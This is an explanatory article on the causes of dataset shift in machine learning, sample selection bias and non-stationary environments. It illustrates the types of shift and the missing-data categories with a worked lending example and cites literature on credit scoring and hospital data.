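# Causes of dataset shift: non-stationary environments and sample selection bias

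## What dataset shift is, and how a cause differs from a type

In machine learning and statistics, dataset shift occurs when the data a model learns from and the data it is later used on follow different distributions. Some combinations of inputs and outcomes are then more common in use than in training, and others are rarer. For example, engineers train a spam filter on a few years of email, but spammers then change how they write, and the filter has to sort messages unlike those it learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives another example, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

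This mismatch has two main causes. The first is sample selection bias, where people collected the training data unevenly, so it misrepresented the target population from the start. The second is a non-stationary environment, where the training data fairly represented its own time and place, but the process that generates the data has since changed or works differently where people use the model.

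According to *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), the term "dataset shift" first appeared in the MIT Press book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela, Masashi Sugiyama and two co-editors compiled the book after a workshop at the 2006 NIPS conference on machine learning.

### One population, described two ways

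Take a lender that wants to predict which applicants will default. It knows one thing about each of them: whether the credit file is thin, meaning that it records little borrowing history, or thick. The file is the covariate x, an input that the model sees, with x=1 for thin and x=0 for thick. The outcome is the label y, with y=1 for default and y=0 for repayment. Every applicant belongs to one of four groups, and suppose their shares of the population are these:

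| | Default (y=1) | Repaid (y=0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin file (x=1) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Thick file (x=0) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The four inner numbers are the joint distribution of x and y, written P(x,y). They add up to 1, and we can calculate any other probability about file thickness and default in this population from them. The right-hand column gives P(x), the distribution of files regardless of outcome, which is half thin and half thick. The bottom row gives P(y), the distribution of outcomes regardless of file, which includes the overall default rate of 25%.

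Each group's default rate is the share of the population that belongs to the group and defaults, divided by the group's share of the population. Thin-file applicants who default make up 0.20 of the population, and all thin-file applicants make up 0.50, so 40% of thin-file applicants default. For thick-file applicants, the rate is 0.05 divided by 0.50, or 10%. These rates are conditional probabilities, written P(y|x) and read "the probability of y given x".

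We can also calculate P(x|y), the share of defaulters or repayers who have each type of file. Of the 0.25 who default, 0.20 have thin files, which is 80%. Of the 0.75 who repay, 0.30 have thin files, which is 40%. This 40% is the share of repayers who have thin files, while the earlier 40% was the share of thin-file applicants who default. The two directions are easy to confuse with real data as well.

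Each set of conditional probabilities, together with the matching totals, is enough to rebuild the table. Thin-file defaulters are 40% of the half with thin files, 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. They are also 80% of the quarter who default, 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. In general:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

These are the two factorisations of the joint distribution. The choice between them is a matter of convenience as long as the population stays the same. It becomes important when the population changes, because one factor in each factorisation may change while the other stays the same.

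### Expected error and the assumption behind it

Suppose the lender's rule is to predict repayment for everyone. It is wrong about every defaulter, 25% of applicants. A second rule predicts default for thin files and repayment for thick ones. It is wrong about the thin-file applicants who repay (0.30) and the thick-file applicants who default (0.05), 35% in all. These figures are expected errors. To get one, go through the cells of the table, ask whether the rule gets that cell wrong, and add up the shares of the cells where it does. As a formula:

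R(h) = Σ ℓ(h(x), y) P(x,y)

Here h(x) is the rule's prediction for an applicant with file x, the sum runs over all four cells, and ℓ is the loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A real lender would probably set a higher loss for an unforeseen default than for turning away a good customer, which would change only ℓ in the formula. Statisticians call the sum the risk of the rule.

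A lender can't see the true distribution of loans, so it picks the rule with the lowest average error on a finite set of past loans. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) explains that this average approaches the expected error as the number of loans grows, provided the loans are drawn independently from a single distribution. A rule that does well on enough past loans will then do about as well on new loans from the same distribution, but this guarantee doesn't extend to loans from a different one.

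Machine learning textbooks usually call this the IID assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe it as the assumption on which most work in machine learning rests. Dataset shift is a failure of the "identically" part. Write P_tr for the training distribution, the one behind the data that the model learns from, and P_te for the target distribution, the one behind the data that people use it on. Moreno-Torres and colleagues' formal definition is then short. Dataset shift occurs when

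P_tr(x,y) ≠ P_te(x,y)

That covers any difference at all, so it is too broad to guide action. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) considers the common situation in which a user has covariates from the target population but no labels, and notes that nobody can meaningfully predict the missing labels without some assumption about the nature of the shift. The standard types of shift are the usual candidates for that assumption, and each assumes that one part of the distribution stays the same.

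### The three standard types

**Covariate shift** means that P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, the share of the lender's applicants with thin files might rise from 50% to 80%, while thin-file applicants still default at a rate of 40% and thick-file applicants at 10%.

**Prior probability shift**, also called label shift, means that P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. The overall default rate might rise from 25% to 50%, while thin files still make up 80% of defaulters and 40% of repayers.

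**Concept shift** means the relation between covariates and label changes. For example, the default rate might fall to 30% among thin-file applicants and rise to 20% among thick-file applicants, while the proportion of each group stays the same.

Multiplying out gives three possible target populations to set beside the original one:

| | Training | Covariate shift | Prior probability shift | Concept shift |
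|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, default | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Thin, repaid | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Thick, default | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Thick, repaid | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Thin files overall | 50% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Default rate overall | 25% | 34% | 50% | 25% |
| Default rate, thin files | 40% | 40% | 67% | 30% |
| Default rate, thick files | 10% | 10% | 25% | 20% |
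| Thin files among defaulters | 80% | 94% | 80% | 60% |
| Thin files among repayers | 40% | 73% | 40% | 47% |

Several of these figures changed even though they are not part of the definitions. Under covariate shift, the overall default rate rises from 25% to 34% because there are more risky applicants, although applicants with a given file are exactly as risky as before. Under prior probability shift, the default rate among thin-file applicants rises from 40% to 67%. González and colleagues observe that for each type, the literature specifies what happens to only two of the four distributions P(x), P(y), P(x|y) and P(y|x), and often doesn't mention the other two.

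Part of what the definitions omit can be calculated. After the prior probability shift, the share of thin files is 0.80 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.60, up from 0.50. The share would have stayed the same only if thin files were equally common among defaulters and repayers, in which case they would be useless for predicting default. González and colleagues argue that, in any two-class problem, a prior probability shift must also change P(x) if the covariates carry any information about the label.

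*The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) incorrectly defines label shift, also called prior probability shift, as a change in P(y) with P(y|x) unchanged. The closing summary of Moreno-Torres and colleagues' paper contains the same error, although the formal definition earlier in that paper is correct. Prior probability shift leaves P(x|y) unchanged, not P(y|x). If thin-file and thick-file applicants keep their default rates of 40% and 10%, the overall rate can change only when the mix of files changes, which is covariate shift.

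A shift can change which of the two earlier rules is better. On the training population, predicting repayment for everyone has an expected error of 25%, compared with 35% for the rule that flags thin files. After the prior probability shift, the first rule is wrong for about half of all applicants and the second for about 30%, so a lender that used its training data to choose between them has picked the worse one.

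In the concept shift column, the share of thin files is still 50% and the overall default rate is still 25%. A lender watching only those two totals would notice nothing, though its estimates for thin and thick files are now wrong by ten percentage points each, in opposite directions. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme example in which all cats are redefined as dogs and all dogs as cats, while the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the switch from unlabelled pictures, however many they had. Kouw and Loog hold that adapting to concept shift is impossible without labelled data from the target population, whereas adapting to covariate or prior probability shift does not require labelled data from both populations. They give the example of a medical model that predicts whether a flu patient will go into remission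 or have complications. By the time doctors use the model, they have begun to count further conditions as complications.

The first of two qualifications to these definitions concerns inputs that never appeared in training. Suppose some new applicants have no credit file, and the lender has never had such an applicant before. The training distribution is consistent with any default rate for them, because it gives them zero probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves a general version of this and concludes that a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined wherever the target data go beyond the range of the training data. Anyone who claims pure covariate shift for these applicants is making an assumption that the training data could never contradict.

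The types can also coincide. If every thin-file applicant defaulted and every thick-file applicant repaid, a rise in the share of thin files would leave both P(y|x) and P(x|y) unchanged, so it would count as both covariate shift and prior probability shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats this as a degenerate case that arises when the covariates determine the label completely.

### Which way causation runs

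Knowing what causes what often indicates which factorisation is more likely to have a part that stays fixed, which numbers alone do not. In an X→Y problem, the covariates cause the label. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the 2009 volume gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years from now from recent smoking habits. The habits affect the disease, but a future tumour cannot affect present habits. In a Y→X problem, the label causes the covariates. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who credit the distinction to Fawcett and Flach, give the example of medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms and the model predicts the disease from the symptoms.

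In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) explain why the causal direction matters by assuming that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. A change in one therefore gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Applied to Storkey's example, this means that a public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, P(x), but not the risk that goes with any particular smoking history, P(y|x), so the result is covariate shift.

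Now take diagnosis during an epidemic. More people have the disease, so P(y) rises, while the disease goes on producing the same symptoms in those who have it, so P(x|y) stays fixed. The result is prior probability shift. In this case the quantity that the doctor wants, the probability of disease given the symptoms, does change, because the same cough is stronger evidence of the disease when the disease is common. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend that a model for such a problem estimate P(x|y) first and then derive P(y|x) from it by Bayes' rule:

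P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

With the lending figures after the prior probability shift, this gives 0.80 × 0.50 / 0.60, the 67% in the table.

The independence of cause and mechanism is an assumption, which Schölkopf and colleagues defend as plausible for mechanisms of nature. The lending example is less clear-cut. A credit file exists before the loan, so a default on that loan cannot have caused it, which supports X→Y. But a thin file does not make anybody miss a payment. Something else, perhaps unsteady work, may well cause both. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) applies a more practical test, based on how the data were produced. If the covariates exist first and somebody then obtains the label from them, as when an annotator labels a text, the problem counts as X→Y. Lending is closer to X→Y on that test too, though the table itself can illustrate any type of shift.

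Moreno-Torres and colleagues build causal direction into their definitions. Covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems, and prior probability shift only in Y→X problems. Concept shift has a version for each: in X→Y problems, P(y|x) changes while P(x) stays fixed, and in Y→X problems, P(x|y) changes while P(y) stays fixed. Kouw and Loog drop the causal condition and classify shifts only by which part of the distribution changed. *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift* (2026) does the same. An advantage of this looser usage is that one can apply it without first determining whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

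### Types and causes

Covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift are types of dataset shift, defined by which part of the distribution changed. A cause is the reason it changed, which the type doesn't identify. Moreno-Torres and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart because they think the literature has often confused them. They write that sample selection bias and non-stationary environments can lead to one or another type of shift, but "they do not constitute dataset shift themselves".

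Two different causes could produce identical figures in every row of the table's covariate shift column, where the lender trained on a population with 50% thin files and now faces one with 80%. The cause would be sample selection bias if 80% of its applicants had thin files all along, but the clerk who compiled the training data took too many records from a branch with older, established customers. It would be a non-stationary environment if the training data were an accurate record and the lender has since begun to advertise to students.

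So the same type of shift can have either cause. One cause can also produce more than one type. In an X→Y problem, according to Moreno-Torres and colleagues, a non-stationary environment may change P(x), which gives covariate shift, or P(y|x), which gives concept shift. The effect of selection depends on whether it favoured certain covariates, certain labels or a mixture. Selection may also cause no shift. If the lender loses a tenth of its records purely at random, the remaining records will have the same four shares, apart from chance variation.

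Not every author separates causes from types in this way. Storkey lists covariate shift and prior probability shift alongside sample selection bias as "real-life reasons" for dataset shift. Course notes on distribution shift from the University of Pennsylvania are closer to Moreno-Torres and colleagues. They describe changes over time, across environments and between subgroups as mostly "an orthogonal property" to the three types, meaning that a change over time could be of any type.

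*Novel Dynamic Ensemble Learning Framework Combat Dataset Shift Case Loss Given Default* (2025) studies models that predict what share of a loan a lender will lose once the borrower has defaulted. It compares the distributions of the features in its training and test data, which come from actual loans, and concludes that covariate shift played a larger part than concept shift. Comparing features gives direct evidence about P(x) but only indirect evidence about P(y|x), so the evidence that the covariates changed is stronger than the evidence that their relation to the label held steady. Even if the conclusion is right, it identifies only the type of shift, and a lender deciding what to do next would also want to know the cause. If the old records were a skewed sample, the lender can draw a better one from the same population. If the borrowers themselves have changed, a better sample of the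 old population would not have helped, and they may change again next year.

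## Sample selection bias and the ways selection can depend on the data

Some process always determines which cases from a population enter the training data. It causes sample selection bias when it makes some cases more likely to be included than others. Researchers sometimes plan this process, but more often it is unplanned, as when certain people don't answer a questionnaire, or when a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

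The selection variable s equals 1 if a case in the population enters the training data and 0 if it does not. The test distribution P_te(x,y) is then P(x,y), the distribution over the whole population, and the training distribution P_tr(x,y) is P(x,y|s=1), the distribution over the selected cases.

For the lender, this reverses the earlier comparison. Its original population, with a default rate of 25%, is now the target, and the training data are a skewed sample of it.

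### The selection formula

Suppose the lender's archive holds every thick file but only a random half of the thin ones. Thin-file defaulters are 0.20 of the population, so those in the archive are 0.10 of the population. Thin-file repayers likewise fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and the two thick-file groups stay at 0.05 and 0.45. These four numbers add up to 0.75 because a quarter of all records is missing. Dividing each by 0.75 gives the shares within the archive: 13.3%, 20%, 6.7% and 60%.

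Bayes' rule gives the general version. There are two ways to write the probability that a case has covariates x and label y and also enters the training data:

P(s=1|x,y) P(x,y) = P(x,y|s=1) P(s=1)

Dividing both sides by P(s=1) gives the training distribution:

P_tr(x,y) = P(s=1|x,y) P(x,y) / P(s=1)

Here P(s=1|x,y) is the probability that a case with values x and y is selected, and P(s=1) is the share of the population that is selected, which is 0.75 in the archive. Only the relative sizes of the selection probabilities affect the result. An archive with a tenth of the thick files and a twentieth of the thin ones would be much smaller but would have the same four shares.

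Two of the standard references print this formula without its divisor. Amos Storkey's chapter in the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues sets the training distribution equal to the selection probability times P(y|x)P(x), and the formal definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues also omits the divisor. In the archive example, the resulting values sum to 0.75, so they aren't a probability distribution. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reprints the formula without the divisor and, for X→Y problems, also omits P(y|x) on the training side, which removes the default rates that a credit model is supposed to learn. Matthias Hein's chapter in the same 2009 volume includes the divisor correctly.

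Moreno-Torres and colleagues weight each training case by 1/P(s=1|x), but the formula requires P(s=1)/P(s=1|x). The missing factor, P(s=1), is the same for every cell, so omitting it doesn't affect comparisons between cells. It does affect estimates of a model's error rate. With their weights, the estimate from the archive is that predicting repayment for everyone is wrong for 33% of applicants, when the true figure is 25%.

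A similar calculation shows what selection does to the default rate within each type of file:

P_tr(y|x) = [P(s=1|x,y) / P(s=1|x)] × P(y|x)

For people with a given file, the default rate in the training data is the true rate multiplied by the probability that a defaulter with that file enters the data, divided by the probability that anyone with that file does. If defaulters and repayers with the same file are equally likely to enter, these two probabilities are equal and the training data show the true rate.

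### Where the categories come from

The usual names for the kinds of selection come from the statistics of missing data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) examines when an analyst may ignore the process that made some values missing. One of its conditions is that the data be "missing at random", which means roughly that the chance of a value being missing may depend on what the analyst can see but not on the missing values themselves. Suppose a survey records everyone's age but only some people's incomes. The incomes are missing at random if rich and poor people of the same age are equally likely to report them, even if older people are less likely to report them than younger people.

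"Missing at random" is a weaker condition than its name suggests, since the missing incomes can differ a great deal from the reported ones. Rubin found that it is enough for Bayesian inference and for inference based directly on the likelihood, provided the parameter of the missing-data process is distinct from the parameter of interest. For inferences that rely on sampling distributions, he also required the observed data to be "observed at random."

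Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the stronger term "missing completely at random" came after Rubin's 1976 paper, and that one later definition of it amounts to Rubin's two conditions combined. They also show that "missing at random" has long been used inconsistently. Rubin's definition concerned only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, while most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print about a variable whose chance of going missing depended on its own value but which happened to be recorded for everyone. Heitjan held that the data were missing at random because nothing was missing, and Diggle held that they were not.

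Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought these ideas to machine learning. She distinguished four ways s can depend on x and y, and matched three to the statisticians' categories. Moreno-Torres and colleagues later named the fourth, selection on the label alone, "missing at random-class".

The machine learning usage of "missing at random" does not exactly match Rubin's definition, because statisticians mostly study cases with some values missing, whereas selection often removes whole cases. If the archive loses thin-file records entirely, the thickness of those files is missing too. The loss then depends on a missing value, so the data are not missing at random under Rubin's definition, although machine learning authors would say they are. The two usages agree if the lender keeps everyone's application form and lacks only some of the outcomes.

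### The four categories in the lending example

Selection is **missing completely at random (MCAR)** when it does not depend on x or y, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1). The two terms then cancel in the selection formula, leaving P_tr(x,y) = P(x,y). In the earlier example, the lender that loses records at random has less data but no dataset shift.

Selection is **missing at random (MAR)** when it depends on the covariates but not on the label once the covariates are known, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|x). The archive that lost half of its thin files is an example. Thin files were equally likely to be lost whether the borrower defaulted or repaid, so the default rates are still 40% for thin files and 10% for thick ones. But thin files now make up only a third of the records, which lowers the overall default rate from 25% to 20%. P(x) has changed while P(y|x) has not, which is covariate shift.

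Now suppose the lender keeps every record of a repaid loan but only a random half of its records of defaults. This is **missing at random-class (MARC)**, where selection depends on the label but, given the label, not on the covariates, so that P(s=1|x,y) = P(s=1|y). Thin files still make up 80% of defaulters and 40% of repayers, so P(x|y) is unchanged, but P(y) has changed. The result is prior probability shift. In the remaining records, the default rate falls to 25% for thin files and about 5% for thick ones.

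The pattern is easier to see in odds. Thin-file applicants have 2 defaults for every 3 repayments in the population, but 1 for every 3 in the records. Thick-file applicants have 1 default for every 9 repayments in the population, but 1 for every 18 in the records. MARC selection always multiplies the odds by the same factor for every kind of applicant, in this case one half.

In the last category, **missing not at random (MNAR)**, selection depends on both the covariates and the label, and knowing one doesn't remove its dependence on the other. Suppose half of the thin-file defaulters' records are missing and all other records are kept. The thin-file default rate falls to 25%, as it did under MARC, but the thick-file rate stays at 10%. The 25% follows from the formula for the rate within a group. Half of thin-file defaulters are selected, compared with 80% of all thin-file applicants, so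 the rate is 0.40 × 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.25.

| | Target population | Half of thin files kept (MAR) | Half of defaulters kept (MARC) | Half of thin-file defaulters kept (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, default | 20.0% | 13.3% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Thin, repaid | 30.0% | 20.0% | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Thick, default | 5.0% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 5.6% |
| Thick, repaid | 45.0% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Thin files overall | 50% | 33% | 46% | 44% |
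| Default rate overall | 25% | 20% | 14% | 17% |
| Default rate, thin files | 40% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Default rate, thick files | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Thin files among defaulters | 80% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
| Thin files among repayers | 40% | 25% | 40% | 40% |

The MNAR example produces concept shift, because the relation between file and default changes, but it also changes the share of thin files. Under the narrower definition by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, it therefore belongs among the combinations where P(x) and P(y|x) both change. They describe such combinations as rarer than the standard types, which is doubtful if losing some of one group's records is enough to produce one. They also describe them as currently impossible to solve, which is hard to reconcile with their own account of a correction by the economist James Heckman that handles some MNAR selection under strong assumptions.

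### The category depends on which covariates the model has

Whether selection counts as MAR depends on what the lender has recorded. The archive that lost half of its thin files contains 60% of the population's defaulters and 80% of its repayers, because thin files are more common among defaulters. If the column that records file thickness is deleted, selection depends on the outcome for anyone using the remaining data, even though the records were lost in the same way.

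Zadrozny concludes that, in practice, the covariates must include every variable that affects selection for the MAR assumption to hold. In her example, a model predicts the side effects of a treatment using data only from patients whose doctors chose to give it to them. Its inputs must include the facts the doctors used to make that choice, even if those facts don't directly affect the side effects.

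The rule is hard to follow because a doctor's reasons for treating a patient may include an impression of how frail the patient looks, which no record contains. Such an omission can't be detected from the training data alone, since the data include only patients whom the doctors treated.

### The dispute over the term

Authors disagree about which of these categories to call "sample selection bias". Storkey reserves the term for selection that depends on the label. He calls this dependence crucial, because "without it there is no bias" and the problem reduces to covariate shift. By contrast, after setting out her four cases, Zadrozny uses the term for the rest of her paper to mean selection that depends on the covariates alone.

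Zadrozny makes the MAR assumption for practical reasons. When selection depends on both x and y, she argues, one cannot learn the right relation from the selected cases without further variables that control selection and are available for every case, including those left out. Econometricians usually work on this harder problem because they want to model how y truly depends on x, so they keep variables that affect only selection out of x. People who build classifiers mostly want good predictions and can include those variables. Zadrozny concedes that the MAR assumption may be false in practice but considers it more realistic than assuming no selection.

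Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "sample selection bias" for all four categories and reject it as a synonym for covariate shift. They count MCAR as a bias that produces no dataset shift. The label is odd, because MCAR is the random sampling that most researchers would want. Hein also uses the term broadly and treats covariate shift as a special case of it, so both usages appear within a few chapters of the 2009 volume.

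Part of the disagreement is about which estimates the selection should be said to bias. A lender that estimates a separate default rate for each type of file will get both rates right, apart from chance variation, even if half of the thin files are missing. Storkey is correct in this sense that there is no bias. But a lender that uses the same archive to estimate its total losses will expect 20% of applicants to default when 25% will.

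The broad usage fits better with the separation between causes and types. Under the narrow usage, people would have to know whether selection depended on the label before they could name the cause, and they often can't learn that from the selected data.

### How selection arises in practice

Surveys are a standard example, because people who are easy to reach differ from people who are not. Storkey notes that a street survey tends to miss people with poor mobility, while a survey in a train station reaches more leisure travellers than commuters, who may be too rushed to answer. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention research that relies on students at the researcher's own university and leaves out groups such as prisoners. If the survey records whatever made people easy to reach, the selection may be MAR.

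In a harder case from Hein, a researcher wants to predict people's incomes, but richer people are less likely to return the questionnaire. Selection then depends on income, which the model is supposed to predict, so the predictions will be too low. Hein uses the example to answer people who blame selection bias on a badly chosen training set. Even a researcher who sent the questionnaire to a perfect random sample would get back a skewed set of answers.

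Measuring instruments can have the same effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe remote sensors that break down or collect data at different rates, so that some parts of the observed area are over-represented. The selection is MAR if a sensor's failure rate depends only on its location and location is among the covariates. Storkey describes a worse case, in which sensors are more likely to fail in the conditions that cause extreme measurements. For example, if a flood washes away a river gauge, the gauge can't record the flood's height.

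Measurement can also bias a sample even when every instrument works. Storkey gives the example of estimating drivers' average speed from the cars that pass a fixed point on a motorway. Suppose half the cars on the road at any moment travel at 60 km/h and half at 120 km/h, evenly spread out. Twice as many fast cars as slow ones will pass the point each hour, so the measured speeds will average 100 km/h, although the cars on the road average 90 km/h.

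People also introduce selection when they clean data they have already collected. For example, someone preparing a dataset of handwritten characters may discard the illegible ones. Because people write some characters less clearly than others, the cleaned dataset will contain too few examples of those characters, and the examples that remain will be unusually neat. A model trained on them may do worse on ordinary handwriting than its developers expect.

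Storkey counts regression to the mean as a further form of selection bias. Suppose that officials pick the regions with the highest rates of an illness, take some measures there and count again a year later. Those regions stood out partly because of bad luck, so their rates would probably have fallen even if the measures did nothing. The officials selected the regions by the same outcome they use to judge the measures, so their sample was the one most likely to improve anyway.

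### Balancing rare classes on purpose

Some selection on the label is deliberate. Fraud and default are often rare, so a training set may need an enormous number of common cases to include enough rare ones. Developers therefore often discard much of the common class until the two classes are about equal in size. Storkey describes this as sample selection bias by design. The selection is MARC, and the developer knows its probabilities.

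The lender balances its data by keeping every defaulter and a random third of the repayers, so half of the remaining records are defaults. The default rate rises from 40% in the population to 67% in the balanced data among thin files, and from 10% to 25% among thick ones. A model that learns these higher rates will greatly overstate the risk of every applicant.

Since the lender knows what it discarded, it can undo the effect. For thin files, the model gives 0.67 to default and 0.33 to repayment. The lender kept one repayer in three, so it multiplies the second number by 3, which gives 0.67 to 1.00, and rescales the two to add up to 1. The result is 40%, the true rate. Alternatively, it can leave the model's output alone and change the cut-off. Hein derives the right cut-off as

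P(s=1|default) / [P(s=1|default) + P(s=1|repaid)]

which here is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%. The lender should predict default only if the balanced model gives a probability above 75%. No applicant reaches that, so the best rule is to predict repayment for everyone. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the lender would flag every thin file, the worse of the two rules compared earlier.

Storkey observes that many practitioners skip this adjustment, and that their classifiers sometimes seem to perform better as a result. His explanation is that the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. A lender that keeps the 50% cut-off on its balanced data is in effect treating an unforeseen default as three times as costly as turning away a good customer. That ratio may be roughly right for some lenders, but it comes from the proportions in the data rather than from what a default costs.

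### Outcomes that exist only where somebody acted

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. It usually has application forms for the applicants it refuses, but it can't use them as labelled training data because they have no outcomes. In credit scoring, trying to deal with these missing outcomes is called reject inference. The general difficulty, that labels exist only for cases where a decision-maker acted in a certain way, is called the selective labels problem. The patients in Zadrozny's example are another case, since nobody observes the side effects of a treatment that a doctor decided against.

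The type of selection depends on how the lender decided. If the lender approved every applicant with a thick file and chose at random among those with thin files, selection depended only on the file and is MAR. Suppose instead that a loan officer interviewed every applicant with a thin file and identified half of those who would have defaulted, perhaps from vague answers about their work. The officer refused those applicants, approved everyone else, and did not record the reasons.

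This lender's outcomes are those in the MNAR column of the table. Among approved applicants with thin files, 25% defaulted. If the lender trains a model on these records and uses it in place of the officer, the model will predict a default rate of 25% for thin files, but 40% of thin-file applicants will default. The rate in the records was lower because of the officer's judgement, which the new system lacks. The records would understate the default rate even more if the officer had been better at spotting defaulters.

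A fixed rule causes a different problem. If the lender refuses every applicant with a thin file, P(s=1|x) is zero for thin files, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call censorship. The records contain only thick-file applicants, 10% of whom defaulted, and would be the same whether the default rate for thin files was 40% or 4%. Hein concludes that nobody can make useful predictions for such regions of the population without further assumptions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues suggest treating censored data as MNAR, whether or not selection depended on the label.

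These problems can carry over from one model to the next. Each model affects who gets a loan, and therefore which outcomes the lender can use to train the next model. If an early model wrongly rates some group as too risky, the lender stops lending to that group and never collects the repayment data that would have corrected the mistake.

### A case from hospital records

Health records are subject to several kinds of selection at once, since people appear in a hospital's data only if they fall ill, seek care and can get to that hospital. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, studied this with MIMIC-IV, a widely used machine learning benchmark that covers more than 200,000 emergency patients at one American hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used All of Us, a research programme with more than 600,000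 participants from across the United States, for the target population.

Liu and colleagues trained models on the hospital's patients to predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Both sources record these conditions, so they could measure how much worse the models did on the broader population. They had searched for prediction tasks on which the error rose by more than a set amount, so their experiments show that such losses occur but can't show how common they are.

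They also tried to identify what determined who was in the hospital data. They started from a few likely factors, such as age and primary language, and used an algorithm to look for others by comparing each variable's average and spread in the two sources. In tests on All of Us data with simulated selection, where the true factors were known, the algorithm found most of them. For the blood pressure task, it picked out other illnesses, insurance type, race, marital status and blood pressure itself.

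The last item matters most for deciding which category applies. The model's inputs included the lower blood pressure reading but not the upper one, and doctors diagnose high blood pressure from both. If the upper reading affected who ended up in the hospital's data, selection depended on a variable closely tied to the label but missing from the model's inputs, which would make it MNAR. The evidence for this is indirect, since a variable can differ between two datasets without having affected selection.

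For a third task, predicting death in hospital, All of Us lacked the necessary data, so Liu and colleagues could only estimate an upper limit on the error. They expected a real loss there too, partly because hospital datasets tend to contain too many of the sickest patients and partly because earlier studies found that mortality models from a single hospital often transfer poorly. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial tool for detecting a dangerous reaction to infection. It was trained on data from three healthcare systems and then used in hospitals across the country, where critics later found that it generalised poorly.

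The comparison is limited because Liu and colleagues treat All of Us as nationally representative, although it consists of people who enrolled in a research programme. They list such collections among the data that selection bias has distorted. The hospital and the programme may also record diagnoses differently. If so, some of the extra error would come from this difference, and would remain even if the hospital's patients were a random sample of the country.

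## Changes in the environment that generates the data

The other main cause of dataset shift is a non-stationary environment, where the process that generates the data differs across time or place. In this case, the lender's archive is accurate, but the lender uses its model on people who differ from those in the archive, or whose files relate differently to their outcomes.

A non-stationary environment can vary from place to place as well as over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention direct-mail marketing, where the share of likely customers varies from one city to the next. In remote sensing, a classifier may fail because the season has changed or because the new region has different terrain. In *Analyzing concept drift and shift from sample data*, Webb, Lee and colleagues call a change over time "concept drift" and a difference between regions or groups of customers "concept shift",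 whichever part of the distribution differs. Their "concept shift" can therefore be a difference in P(x) alone, which most other authors would call covariate shift.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The causal direction of a problem determines which factor a change in the environment can alter, and so which type of shift follows:

| Problem | What changes | Type of shift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
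| X→Y | The mix of covariates | Covariate shift | The lender advertises to students, so more applicants have thin files |
| X→Y | The label for given covariates | Concept shift | A recession raises the default rate among applicants with the same files |
| Y→X | The mix of labels | Prior probability shift | An epidemic makes a disease more common |
| Y→X | The covariates for a given label | Concept shift | A new scanner produces different images of the same disease |

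Real events often change more than one of these. A recession, for example, affects both who applies for loans and who repays them. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, say that shifts in healthcare usually occur jointly. They also warn that the same statistical change can have different causes. P(y|x) might change because the causal mechanism changed or because a hidden factor became more common, and these two causes call for different remedies.

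### A new population or a new mix of hidden sources

The simplest change is in who the model is used on. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model developed from hospital admissions and then used by general practitioners. Hospital patients are typically sicker, and a doctor has often already referred them. The model's risk estimates may therefore be wrong for patients at an earlier stage of the same disease.

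A change in the population is harder to recognise when no covariate records it. Suppose half of the lender's thin-file applicants have steady work and default at a rate of 20%, while the other half have unsteady work and default at a rate of 60%. Together they default at the usual 40%. The lender doesn't ask about work. A large local employer then closes, and three quarters of thin-file applicants now have unsteady work. The default rate for thin-file applicants as a whole rises to 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%, although people in each kind of work are as risky as before.

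Storkey calls this source component shift. The data come from several sources, each with its own characteristics, and the proportions of the sources change. If k stands for the source, then

P(x,y) = Σ P(k) P(x,y|k)

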